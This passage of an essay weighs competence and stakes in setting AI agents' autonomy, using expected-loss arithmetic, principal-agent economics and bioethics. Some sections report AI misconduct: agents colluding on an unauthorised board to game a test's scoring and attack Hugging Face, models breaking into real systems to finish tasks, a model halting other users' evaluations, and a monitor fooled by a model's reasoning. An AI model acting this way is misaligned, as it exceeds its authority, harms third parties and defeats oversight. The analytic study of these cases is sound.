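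These thresholds depend on the consequences. An unwanted calendar is less annoying on a large screen, where it covers less of the user's work. If that raises its score from 0 to 0.4, LookOut can go ahead once it is 67% likely to be right. Horvitz's rule takes the stakes fully into account, but only in setting the thresholds. LookOut still needs an estimate of how likely it is to be right. Users could also set the thresholds by hand, and Horvitz notes that doing so implies a set of scores even if nobody has written them down.

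Researchers now apply the same approach to agents built on language models. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives Chow's threshold for an agent that can either act or pass the decision to a person. If the person's labour costs $5 and an error costs $500, the agent should act only if it is at least 99% likely to be right. This threshold is slightly stricter than the 98.75% implied by the earlier example because the paper assumes the person is never wrong.

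*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) allows for a senior agent that takes over the task and may also get it wrong. Once the junior agent has finished its work, it should escalate only if its chance of being right is below *q* − *γ*/*L*, where *q* is the senior's chance of being right, *γ* is the cost of escalating, and *L* is the loss from a wrong answer. With the same $5 cost and $500 loss, and a senior that is right 97% of the time, the threshold is 96%. A junior that is 96.5% likely to be right should go ahead, because the senior's extra half a percentage point is worth only $2.50. A junior that is more reliable than its senior should never escalate.

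### Knowing which actions to check

So far we have assumed a single error rate for each agent, but some of an agent's actions are riskier than others. An agent that can identify the riskier ones can help its supervisor decide which to check, which a low error rate alone does not do. Franc and colleagues write that in safety-critical work, estimating when a model errs "can be as important as its average performance".

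The agent that is wrong 4% of the time makes 40 errors in 1,000 actions. If it marks 100 of those actions as doubtful, and they include 35 of the errors, checking only the doubtful actions costs $500. The supervisor catches 28 of those 35 errors and misses seven, and the other five are in actions nobody checks. The total cost, including the 12 uncaught errors, is $6,500, compared with $9,000 for checking everything and $20,000 for checking nothing.

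This agent should therefore act alone on the 900 of its 1,000 actions that it doesn't mark as doubtful, because only about 0.6% of them are wrong, even though its overall error rate is more than three times the threshold. A second agent that is wrong only 3% of the time but doesn't mark doubtful actions would need a check on every action, which would cost $8,000 in total. The first agent is cheaper to use and gets more autonomy, although it is less accurate.

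The same information can also reduce a good agent's autonomy. The agent that is wrong 0.5% of the time makes five errors in 1,000 actions, and the earlier calculation let it take all 1,000 alone. If it could mark 20 actions as doubtful and four of the five errors were among them, that group would have a 20% error rate despite the agent's low average, and checking those 20 would cut the total cost from $2,500 to $1,000.

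An agent needs only discrimination to mark the right actions for checking, but calibration matters when somebody has to decide how much doubt justifies a check, especially if the agent decides for itself. In the running example, the agent should ask for a check whenever its chance of being right is below 98.75%. If it overstates its confidence by two percentage points, it will report 99% for an action with a 3% chance of being wrong and act alone, which loses the company an average of $7 compared with checking. If it understates its confidence by the same amount, it will ask for a check on an action with only a 0.5% chance of being wrong, which wastes an average of $3.

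*Act or Escalate?* proves that the expected cost rises with the size of such a bias in either direction. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. This worked better than a single threshold in a test on remote-sensing images. Similarly, if an agent is overconfident only about refunds in foreign currencies, a supervisor could require higher confidence only for those refunds.

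Good calibration also makes an agent's error rate easier to estimate. Chow showed that the error rate can be calculated from how often a system declines to answer at different confidence thresholds. If the system's probabilities are right, the answers it gives with 95% confidence are wrong 5% of the time, so counting the answers at each confidence level shows how many errors to expect, without anyone checking the answers. If the agent is overconfident, the same calculation underestimates the errors, so somebody has to measure the agent's calibration before relying on the estimate.

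### Rare disasters

A common objection to calculations like these is that an average can hide a rare but very large loss. Suppose 99 out of every 100 wrong actions cost $100 and the other costs $40,100. The average is still $500, so the threshold is still 1.25% and the agent with the 0.5% error rate still acts alone. About once in every 20,000 actions, it will cause a $40,100 loss, which a small company might not survive.

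The calculation treats that loss as 401 times as bad as a loss of $100. A risk-averse person gives large losses more than proportional weight, which is why people buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average. If the company counts the $40,100 loss as three times as bad as its dollar value, the average weighted loss is (0.99 × $100) + (0.01 × $120,300), or about $1,302, and the threshold falls from 1.25% to 0.48%. The agent that is wrong 0.5% of the time now needs supervision, but one that is wrong 0.1% of the time still doesn't.

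Aversion to risk therefore raises the standard an agent has to meet, but the agent's error rate still determines whether it meets that standard. If the disaster is bad enough, the maximum acceptable error rate can be lower than any agent could realistically demonstrate, and the competence view then leads to the same decision as the stakes-only view. If the company gives the disaster infinite weight, the maximum is zero. But supervision isn't good enough in that case either, because a supervisor who catches 80% of errors still lets a fifth of the disasters through. The company would have to give up the task or find a safer way of doing it.

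The objection does expose a weakness in the rule, which uses a single error rate for all kinds of mistakes. If another agent is also wrong 0.5% of the time, but one in ten of its errors costs $40,100, its average error costs $4,100. Checking it then saves $16.40 per action, even for a company that isn't averse to risk, which is about the same as for the agent that is wrong 4% of the time. The company can allow for this by calculating *edL* separately for each kind of error and comparing the total with *c*.

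Two agents can do the same job and differ in how badly they fail, so evidence of competence has to include which mistakes an agent makes as well as how many. The loss from an error depends on the agent as well as the task, though the stakes-only view tends to assume it depends on the task alone.

### Letting the evidence change the permissions

Several recent proposals would build this reasoning into the permissions that AI agents receive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers use data on an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval requirements, "rather than setting autonomy levels statically". It predicts that agents will carry out chains of actions too long for people to approve each one. It also advises organisations deploying agents to match human intervention to the risk and reversibility of each action, so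 competence and stakes would both count.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose what they call graduated authority in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026). An agent builds a reputation, a public record of how reliably it has done past tasks. Whoever delegates the work then decides how much to trust it with a particular task. An agent the delegator trusts little faces mandatory oversight and limits on the value of its transactions, while one with a strong reputation works with minimal intervention. An agent whose reputation suddenly drops loses its permissions immediately.

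Tomašev and colleagues recognise that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. Its error rate would then be accurate only for that kind of work. They suggest replacing the single reputation score with separate credentials for particular skills, such as translating legal documents. In high-stakes areas such as healthcare or critical infrastructure, they would give even a trusted agent access only for the duration of one task, with a person's approval where appropriate.

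*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a prototype in which an agent's permissions depend on whether the evidence behind them still applies. The test agent places orders with a simulated stockbroker. Its owner sets a ceiling of $30,000 per order, but its evaluation supports autonomous orders of only up to $10,000. When the simulated market moves into conditions that the evaluation didn't cover, the limit drops to $1,000 and the agent can only propose practice orders for a person to approve. The agent regains its earlier permissions when the market returns to normal.

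The evaluation results were genuine throughout, but for a while they did not apply to the market the agent was in. Replacing the underlying model also reduced the agent's permissions, while changing the colour theme of its dashboard did not. Some argue that evidence about AI agents goes out of date too easily to be useful. One answer is that the system can record what each piece of evidence depends on and stop relying on it when that changes, although it can respond only to changes that somebody thought to monitor.

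Shajari also ran two policies on identical evidence. After the same change in the market, a cautious policy gave the agent a $1,000 limit and no real trading, while a more risk-tolerant one gave it $5,000 and let it keep trading for real. As in the example of the $40,100 loss, people can agree about how reliable an agent is and still disagree about how much freedom to give it. These tests show that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules reduce losses or that $1,000 is the right limit. They cover only the loss and recovery of permissions. Shajari describes how an agent could earn wider permissions through a good record but did not test this.

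Letting an agent earn wider permissions is riskier than narrowing them, and Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, argue that it is safe only beneath a fixed ceiling. When users authorise an agent, they set the most it may ever do under that authorisation. The agent's permissions can shrink at any time and can grow back towards the ceiling if the evidence supports that, but only a new decision by the user can raise the ceiling. ExxonMobil's ceiling, by contrast, can be higher for a more capable agent.

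Zhang and Zhang give two reasons why a good record should not raise the ceiling on an agent's autonomy. A record of completed tasks shows that an agent usually does its work well, but not that it would resist instructions an attacker had hidden in a web page. The agent may also have produced much of the record itself, as when a coding agent runs its own tests and reports that they passed. Zhang and Zhang therefore want any evidence meant to guarantee security to come from a source the agent cannot control, such as an independent evaluator or a person who gives fresh approval.

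Their design keeps part of each view. The ceiling stays the same however well the agent performs, as the stakes-only view requires, and competence determines how much the agent may do beneath it. How high to set the ceiling is still in dispute. If a company sets it at drafting refunds for a person to approve, the agent will never be allowed to pay a refund itself, even if its record is perfect.

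## The case that greater capability calls for tighter limits

An agent that makes fewer mistakes can still do more damage. Suppose a company's refund agent is wrong 4% of the time, and an uncorrected mistake costs $500 on average. The company replaces it with a more capable agent that is wrong 2% of the time. The new agent handles larger accounts and can edit customer records, so an uncorrected mistake now costs $1,500 on average. By the expected-loss rule, the average loss from an unsupervised action rises from $20 to $30.

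Checking the better agent is also worth more. A $5 check that catches 80% of mistakes prevented $16 in losses per action with the old agent and prevents $24 with the new one. The company should let the new agent act alone only if it is wrong less than about 0.42% of the time, compared with 1.25% for the old one.

These figures are compatible with the competence view, because its rule already multiplies the error rate by the loss. But they undermine the assumption that a better agent has earned more autonomy. The expected loss also depends on why the loss per mistake tripled. If the new agent handled the same refunds with the same access, a mistake would presumably still cost about $500, and the expected loss would fall to $10. Losses grow partly because people give bigger jobs to more capable agents, and partly because a capable agent can do harm that its predecessor could not.

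Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview says the model was the company's best-aligned so far, meaning that it most reliably behaved as intended, but probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. It compares the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads harder climbs and can take clients to more dangerous places. Anthropic adds that capable models often work in ways ordinary users find hard to follow, and that people are tempted to watch them less closely because they are so useful.

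If a reviewer can't follow the agent's methods, they catch fewer of its mistakes. Suppose the reviewer catches only half of the new refund agent's mistakes, compared with 80% of the old one's. Even if the reviewer checks every action, the average loss from missed mistakes rises from $4 to $15. Restricting what the agent can access may then help the company more than paying for more checks of the same kind.

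Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) separates the chance that a model attempts something harmful from the chance that the attempt succeeds. A model that is half as likely to try but three times as likely to succeed is one and a half times as likely to cause harm. Anthropic judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview to be "very low, but higher than for previous models".

However, more capability doesn't always mean more danger. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a "capability–control gap" between what AI systems can do and what people can monitor and interrupt. The gap doesn't widen if control improves as fast as capability, and even a widening gap may leave an adequate margin of safety.

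### Delegating to an agent with different aims

A good record shows how well an agent can do a job, but not what it is trying to achieve. An accountant who steals from her employer is more dangerous if she is good at accounting. Economists study this as a problem between a *principal*, who hands over a decision, and an agent, who knows more but may want something different. *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (2026) describes the usual solution, in which the principal fixes a set of allowed actions and the agent chooses among them.

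Bengt Holmström developed this approach in the 1970s and 1980s. In a simple version, the right budget for a project is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000. Only the project manager knows the right figure, but the manager always wants to spend $20,000 more than that. Suppose also that missing the right figure by twice as much is four times as bad. Head office should then let the manager spend anything up to $80,000, because the cap changes the manager's spending only when the right figure is above $60,000, and the right figure then averages $80,000.

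If the manager wants to overspend by $40,000, the best cap falls to $60,000. If the manager wants to overspend by $50,000 or more, head office should fix the budget at $50,000 and ignore what the manager knows. Political scientists call this the *ally principle*: a principal should give more discretion to agents whose aims are closer to its own.

In these models, an agent's knowledge is still a reason to delegate. Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) shows that a principal should hand a decision to a better-informed agent, rather than just ask for advice, unless their aims conflict too much relative to the principal's uncertainty. A principal who knows very little can therefore gain from delegating even to a somewhat biased agent. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. This is a reason to be wary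 of requiring approval from people who know less than the agent, though a reviewer who can recognise mistakes is better placed than the principal in this model.

Becoming more competent doesn't correct an agent's aims. A manager who wants to spend $20,000 too much will still do so whenever the cap allows it, even after learning to estimate the right budget perfectly. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an agent's different aims outweigh its extra knowledge. Alice can open a box that is equally likely to cost her $5, win her $3 or win her $8. If she always opens it, she wins $2 on average. Bob can learn one amount that is not in the box before he decides. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, letting him decide would raise her average to $2.33. But Bob is equally likely to value opening the box at $4 more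 or $3 less than Alice does, which brings her average down to $1.92, so she should decide for herself even though Bob knows more.

Herrmann and colleagues point out that earlier models, including Dessein's and one by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997), assume the principal knows the agent's bias. Aghion and Tirole found delegation more attractive when the agent is well informed and shares the principal's aims. With AI systems, the principal is usually unsure about both. Herrmann and colleagues prove that trusting an agent with every possible decision requires near-perfect agreement on aims, but delegating one kind of decision can be worthwhile despite considerable disagreement. For example, people hire financial advisers even though they would rather not pay the fees.

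They also consider an agent's *reach*, the options available to it. If Bob can open profitable boxes that Alice can't, she may gain by delegating to him. If he shares her aims, he will leave bad boxes closed. But if one of the extra boxes costs Alice $50 and pays Bob $10, his greater reach gives him a new way to harm her.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) shows how giving an AI system more information can improve the best outcome and worsen the worst one. Suppose 40% of patients need a risky treatment. Treating someone who needs it scores 1, treating someone who doesn't scores −1, and treating nobody scores 0. A doctor who can't tell the patients apart should treat nobody. She then lets an AI use an extra fact about each patient, which happens to separate those who need treatment from those who don't.

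An honest AI identifies the right patients, and the average score is 0.4. A hostile one can report that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. This agrees with the 40% overall rate the doctor already knows, so she cannot detect the lie. She treats the whole larger group, though none of them need treatment, and the average score is −0.6. If these were the only two possibilities, she should use the AI only when she is at least 60% sure it is honest.

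Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting the share of patients the AI can influence. If only 25% of patients need treatment, and the extra fact singles out 1% of the population, a misaligned AI can cause at most 1% to be wrongly treated. The limit also reduces the possible benefit. The model assumes that a misaligned AI's goals are exactly opposed to the doctor's, which is an extreme case.

*Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers a principal who knows only the largest bias the agent might have. It proves that a rule designed for that bias also protects the principal against every smaller one. But the rule restricts an agent who shares the principal's aims as much as one who doesn't.

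### How developers apply this view

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, largely because of its hacking ability. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they use it only for cybersecurity. The company's safety policy did not require this restriction.

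The restriction was mainly meant to prevent people from misusing the model, so it limited who could use the model more than what the model could do unsupervised. Inside Anthropic, staff found the model more reliable than earlier ones and often gave it more access with less frequent human involvement. They then observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. When a researcher asked one of these versions to stop a single evaluation, it shut down similar evaluations belonging to every user, despite warnings to be careful. Anthropic urged its outside partners not to use the model where reckless actions could cause hard-to-reverse harm.

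In June, Anthropic (2026) released a later model in two configurations, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because the model was so capable. Fable 5, the version for general use, has extra safeguards against hacking. A developer can therefore restrict the most dangerous uses of a capable model without withholding it altogether.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a general policy of restricting access more tightly for more capable models. Anyone could download deliberately limited models for learning, but only vetted organisations could use the most capable ones, with records of who used them. A model shown to be safe would get the widest access its tier allows, but its stated purpose could not move it to a less restricted tier than its capability requires.

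Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company uses in training, makes a related argument about the model's values. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, write that training is imperfect and could give Claude harmful values without anyone noticing, including Claude. They therefore want it to put not undermining appropriate human oversight ahead of its other values, including its broader ethical judgement. They compare four cases:

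| | The model accepts human correction | The model resists correction |
|---|---|---|
| **Its values are good** | People lose a little by overruling it | Things may go well, but only by luck |
| **Its values are bad** | People can prevent disasters | The result could be catastrophic |

Suppose that accepting correction forgoes 1 unit of benefit when the model's values are good and prevents 1,000 units of harm when they are bad. Accepting correction is then worthwhile if the chance of bad values is above about 0.1%. Greater capability can raise the first number as well as the second, because overruling a brilliant, well-meaning agent forgoes more than overruling a mediocre one. The argument for tighter limits therefore requires the possible harm to grow faster than the benefits people give up.

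Flawed training could also produce a model that has bad values and resists correction. A written rule that oversight comes first doesn't ensure that the model learned to follow it. Askell and colleagues try to reduce this risk by making the priority hold whether or not Claude accepts their reasons for it, but outside limits would still be needed if the training failed.

In the constitution, Askell and colleagues say they intend to relax these restrictions and give Claude more autonomy as trust grows. They say trust usually depends on insight into an agent's "intentions and abilities", gained through direct checks, a track record or both.

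### Capable models that broke into real systems

Several incidents in 2026 showed that a model can be very good at a task and still behave badly while doing it. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents used the board and worked together to trick the test's scoring system into accepting cheats.

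Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. It later found a fourth incident. The test instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also discusses a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately connected it.

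Anthropic at first considered its own incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that their targets were simulated. In September, after a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had been willing to cause harm to finish the task. It found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. These models were therefore much less hostile than the AI in Fudenberg and Liang's example, but they still did things their developers did not want.

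The incidents are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary work, because the models had been told to carry out cyberattacks and lacked the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products.

Models of similar ability also behaved differently. An internal research model roughly as capable as Mythos 5 stopped its attack once it realised the system was real. That may have been luck, since it usually continued when Anthropic reran parts of the test. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 matches or exceeds Mythos 5 on its internal cybersecurity tests. Models may act differently in a simulation than in real use, but these results are evidence against automatically tightening or loosening limits whenever capability rises.

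### Evidence about aims as well as skill

Defenders of the competence view can accept nearly all of this. They can reply that an organisation should still consider an agent's skill, even though it also needs evidence about the agent's aims. If two agents have equally trustworthy aims and their mistakes would do equal harm, the one that makes fewer mistakes should still get more autonomy.

An organisation can also influence an agent's aims. *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* treats training, screening and internal controls as ways to bring an agent's choices closer to what the principal wants, at a cost. The organisation can instead limit the agent's reach. If the refund company gives its new agent only the accounts and access the old one had, it can get the lower error rate without the larger losses.

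But evidence about aims is harder to obtain than evidence about skill. In tests before Mythos 5's release, Anthropic found its behaviour slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview's, about as aligned as that of the recent Opus 4.8, and better aligned than that of all other earlier Claude models. Anthropic did not learn from those tests that the model could behave as badly as it did in the incident. When the company later tested a new automated monitor on the record of the incident, the monitor concluded from Mythos 5's written reasoning that the targets were simulated.

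When evidence about an agent's aims is this weak, it makes sense to base its limits on the worst conduct that nobody can rule out, and that conduct can do more harm if the agent is more capable. Such limits may restrict some agents that deserve more freedom. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic may impose controls on Claude that it would regret if it could verify that Claude's values are trustworthy.

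## How the stakes change the competence required

The stakes-only view and the competence view often lead to the same decision. They led to different decisions about two agents, one wrong 0.5% of the time and the other 4%, when a mistake cost $500 and a $5 check caught 80% of mistakes. If only the loss changes, the error rate above which checking saves money on average is $6.25 divided by the loss.

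| Cost of an uncorrected mistake | Threshold error rate | Agent wrong 0.5% of the time | Agent wrong 4% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 6.25% | Acts alone | Acts alone |
| $500 | 1.25% | Acts alone | Needs a check |
| $50,000 | 0.0125% | Needs a check | Needs a check |

If each mistake costs $100, checking 1,000 of the worse agent's actions would cost $5,800, including the mistakes that checking misses, compared with $4,000 for leaving its 40 mistakes uncaught. If each mistake costs $50,000, leaving even the better agent unchecked would cost $250,000, compared with $55,000 for checking it. Checking becomes the less expensive option above $156.25 per mistake for the worse agent and above $1,250 for the better one. The choice depends on which agent is doing the work only between those two figures. Outside that range, the stakes alone are enough to decide, and neither agent's error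 rate needs to be measured.

The width of this middle band depends on how much the agents' error rates differ. If every agent were wrong between 1% and 1.5% of the time, the band would run only from about $417 to $625, and a company would gain little by telling the agents apart. But an agent that is wrong once in 10,000 actions could act alone at stakes up to $62,500, so the advice to check everything at $50,000 holds only as long as no agent is that reliable.

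Competence still matters when a mistake costs $50,000, though it no longer decides whether these two agents get autonomy. With one check on every action, 1,000 actions cost $55,000 with the better agent and $405,000 with the worse one, so the company should give the work to the better agent if it can. It should also check the worse agent more. If each additional check caught 80% of the remaining mistakes, a total of three checks per action would be worth paying for with the better agent and four with the worse.

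### The error rate inside a stakes-only rule

Suppose a company lets any agent act alone if a mistake would cost no more than $500. This rule leads to the same decisions as the expected-loss rule would if every agent were wrong 1.25% of the time. Any other cut-off also implies an error rate, which is $6.25 divided by the cut-off.

| Error rate assumed for every agent | The agent may act alone if a mistake costs no more than |
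|---|---|
| 100% | $6.25 |
| 10% | $62.50 |
| 1.25% | $500 |
| 0.5% | $1,250 |

The customer-service agent pays refunds under $50 without approval. If a wrong refund loses its full value, and checks cost as much and catch as many errors as they do here, that cut-off is right for an agent that is wrong 12.5% of the time. The manager who chose $50 may never have considered that error rate, but can still ask whether the agent's actual rate is close to it.

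A company that assumes the wrong error rate loses money by either skipping checks that are worth their cost or requiring checks that aren't. Under the $500 cut-off, the agent with the 4% error rate acts alone when a mistake would cost $400. A $5 check would prevent an average of $12.80 in losses, so skipping it costs the company an average of $7.80 each time. The agent with the 0.5% error rate needs approval when a mistake would cost $600, even though the $5 check prevents an average of only $2.40 in losses.

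Defenders of a fixed cut-off can reply that measuring agents also costs money. If the company is wasting $2.60 on each of 1,000 actions, it loses $2,600, and it would be foolish to spend $10,000 finding that out. This is a good reason for a small business to use a simple rule, but a much weaker one for a company whose agent takes a million such actions and wastes $2.6 million.

The cut-off also assumes that every check costs the same and works equally well. If only a specialist charging $50 can review some actions, the cut-off for those actions should be ten times as high.

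### When nobody knows the error rate

Assuming a 100% error rate follows from *minimax* reasoning, which means choosing the option whose worst possible result is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended this in 1950 for decisions in which nobody knows the relevant probabilities. If an agent's error rate could be anything, the worst case is that it is always wrong, even though nobody would employ such an agent. Letting it act alone then costs the full loss, while supervision costs $5 plus a fifth of the loss, because the supervisor misses a fifth of the mistakes. Autonomy is cheaper only when the loss is below $6.25.

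The stakes-only view has its clearest justification when nobody knows anything about any agent, because the answer is then the same for every agent and depends only on the stakes. But in practice, almost no one who holds this view would demand a check on every action that could lose $7. Their higher cut-offs depend on some belief about how often agents go wrong.

Anyone using minimax reasoning also has to decide what to be pessimistic about. The $6.25 figure is based on assuming the worst about the agent but trusting the supervisor to catch 80% of mistakes. If the supervisor might miss every mistake, checking only adds $5 to the worst case, and someone who assumed the worst about both would never pay for it.

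People usually know something about an agent without knowing its exact error rate. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) gives a rule for such cases. It begins with a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. A person picks an urn and a colour, and wins $100 if a ball drawn from that urn has that colour. People often don't mind which colour they bet on but prefer the urn with the known mixture.

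No single probability can explain this. Someone who thinks black has less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn must think red has more than a 50% chance, and should want to bet on red. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people consider a whole set of probabilities, calculate a bet's average value under each, and judge the bet by the lowest. If the unknown urn could hold anything from 30 to 70 black balls, a bet on either colour is worth $30 by this method, compared with $50 for the known urn. *Maxmin expected utility* means choosing the option whose lowest average is highest.

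Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that people decide this way if and only if their preferences meet certain conditions. Most are standard, such as ranking the options consistently, but two do most of the work:

- *Uncertainty aversion* means that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. Someone who tosses a coin to choose a colour in the unknown urn has a 50% chance of winning whatever the mixture, which is better than the $30 valuation of either colour.
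- *Certainty-independence* means that mixing two options with the same guaranteed result doesn't change which one a person prefers.

If an agent's error rate lies somewhere in a range, the rule says it should act alone only if the top of the range is no higher than the threshold, because expected loss is highest there whether or not the agent is supervised. This is the expected-loss rule when the range is a single number, and Wald's rule when it runs from 0% to 100%.

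Suppose a company knows that a familiar agent is wrong between 1% and 1.2% of the time, while a new one could be wrong anywhere between 0.2% and 4% of the time. If a mistake would lose $500, the company can let the familiar agent act alone but not the new one, although the new one could be five times as reliable. An agent can therefore gain autonomy when evidence rules out high error rates, even if the best estimate of its error rate doesn't change.

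Leonard Savage suggested another approach, which is to minimise the greatest possible regret, meaning the extra cost of a choice compared with the best choice for the true error rate. Here, that means using the middle of the range of possible error rates instead of the top. The new agent would be treated as wrong 2.1% of the time. It would still need a check at $500, but it could act alone up to about $298, compared with $156.25 under maxmin. An agent nobody knows anything about would be treated as wrong half the time.

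Maxmin gives full weight to the highest error rate in the range, however unlikely it is, and the theorem doesn't determine how wide the range should be. A nervous manager and a relaxed one can choose different ranges from the same test results and both follow the rule. They will still disagree about how much autonomy the agent should get, but they can at least investigate the source of the disagreement, which is now about which error rates the evidence has ruled out.

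### Sliding thresholds and ceilings

An organisation can combine stakes and competence by requiring more confidence as the possible harm grows. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026), a conceptual paper that reports no tests, proposes such a rule for AI agents. Under this rule, an agent may act alone only if it is likely enough that the agent has understood the request, relied on acceptable evidence, used a permitted method and had the authority to act. The required probability stays the same or rises as the action becomes more severe.

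Armesto and Kolb don't say how fast the required competence should rise with the stakes, but the expected-loss rule gives an answer. With the same check as before, the agent needs to be at least 93.75% likely to be right when a mistake would cost $100, 98.75% at $500 and 99.9875% at $50,000. The agent counts as right only if all four conditions hold. For example, a travel agent that finds the cheapest flight using last year's travel policy has failed, even if the flight is a good one.

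The required confidence should also depend on the combined effect of the agent's actions. Armesto and Kolb point out that a company may let someone draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not do both in the same piece of work.

The other way to combine the factors is to use a fixed ceiling, as in Zhang and Zhang's design, but set it according to the stakes. In Armesto and Kolb's example, an agent that rebooks business trips may hold a new fare without asking only if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It has to ask about a $250 increase, however many trips it has rebooked correctly.

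With a sliding threshold, a good enough agent can act alone however high the stakes, because the required error rate falls as the stakes rise but never reaches zero. An agent that is wrong once in 10,000 actions could act alone when a mistake would cost $20,000. If the company instead let agents act alone only up to a ceiling of $10,000, it would pay $5 to check each of these actions and prevent an average loss of only $1.60.

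The other $3.40 buys protection in case the company has misjudged the agent. If the agent is wrong once in 1,000 actions, each check prevents $16 in losses, so the ceiling is worth having if there is more than about a 24% chance that the true error rate is that high. The ceiling also limits the damage from an agent with bad aims.

The competence view can also imply a ceiling. Suppose no available test can rule out an error rate of 0.1%. Under maxmin, no agent may then act alone when a mistake would cost more than $6,250, whatever its record. Unlike supporters of the stakes-only view, supporters of the competence view would raise this ceiling if a better test became available.

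### Can a standard of competence depend on risk?

Bioethicists have argued since 1984 about whether riskier decisions require more ability from a patient. A patient may decide about her own treatment if she can understand the options and choose between them well enough, which is called *decision-making capacity*. If she lacks this capacity, somebody else decides for her. Bioethicists often call it "competence", although it concerns choices about one's own life and not how reliably one does a job.

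An English court took the view that "the more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." On this view, a mildly confused patient might have the capacity to choose between two similar antibiotics but not to stop the treatment keeping her alive. Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 publications on the question and found that 22 supported a capacity threshold that varies with risk.

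Drane's 1984 article seems to have started the debate. He wanted to avoid both shutting competent patients out of decisions and failing to protect incompetent ones from harmful choices. Buchanan and Brock also defended a variable standard in *Deciding for Others* (1986). They argued, Berens and Kim report, that it better balances a patient's self-determination and her well-being, and later added that it matches how people judge competence in everyday life.

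The choice of standard affects which errors doctors make. According to *Risk-Sensitive Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity* (Kim and Berens, 2023), compared with a fixed threshold, one that rises with risk lets more of the incompetent patients make low-risk decisions and shuts more of the competent patients out of high-risk ones. This is similar to the expected-loss argument, in which a company accepts more cheap mistakes and pays to prevent expensive ones.

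Some psychiatrists already adjust the competence they require to the risk of the decision. *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study, describes a woman with anorexia and a swallowing disorder. An assessor first found that she lacked the capacity to decide what to eat. After a speech and language therapist explained that certain foods carried less risk of choking than people had thought, a psychiatrist found that she had capacity. The two assessors might have disagreed anyway, but the reported reason for the change was the lower risk, not an improvement in her ability to decide.

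Mark Wicclair raised the best-known objection. Suppose a patient has appendicitis, and an operation would be fairly safe but refusing it could kill her. If the standard of competence rises with risk, she might be competent to accept the operation but not to refuse it. This seems odd, because she faces a single choice and needs to understand the same facts either way. *The Inadequacy of Incompetence* (Culver and Gert, 1990) therefore treats accepting and refusing as the same kind of decision. The philosopher John Harris called it "palpable nonsense" to say that someone could be competent to do one but not the other.

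Wilks (1997), in *The Debate over Risk-related Standards of Competence*, argues that it can take far less insight to see that a safe option is good than to see that a risky option is better. A patient may understand that an operation will probably make her well, but not understand enough to judge whether refusing it would be better still. Similarly, Wilks says, an acrobat of middling skill can sensibly walk a tightrope with a safety net but would be foolhardy to try it without one. It seems natural to say that the acrobat is competent to walk the tightrope only with the net.

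Critics answered that walking with a net and walking without one are two tasks, whereas the patient has only one decision to make. Lawlor (2016), in *Cake or death?*, responds with an Eddie Izzard joke in which an inquisitor offers people a choice between cake and death. This is one decision, and a very easy one, but there is good reason to demand more competence from someone who answers "death". Lawlor argues that the *standard* for acting on an answer can differ even though the person's *degree* of competence is the same whichever answer they give. Wicclair's objection works against the claim that people become less able when they choose the risky option, but Wilks never made that claim.

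Lawlor does, however, reject one of Wilks's claims, that checking less carefully whether people meet a standard is the same as lowering it. Wilks compares this to making an exam easier, which lowers the standard for a grade. Lawlor imagines a man who has never learned the English word "death" and asks for cake. The man plainly isn't competent to make the choice, but it is fine to give him the cake because it doesn't matter whether he is competent.

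Lawlor thinks the difference matters in hospitals. Staff can accept a patient's consent without having tested his capacity, and assess it only if he refuses. But if they already know how competent he is and will overrule a refusal, they would be deceiving him by offering a choice.

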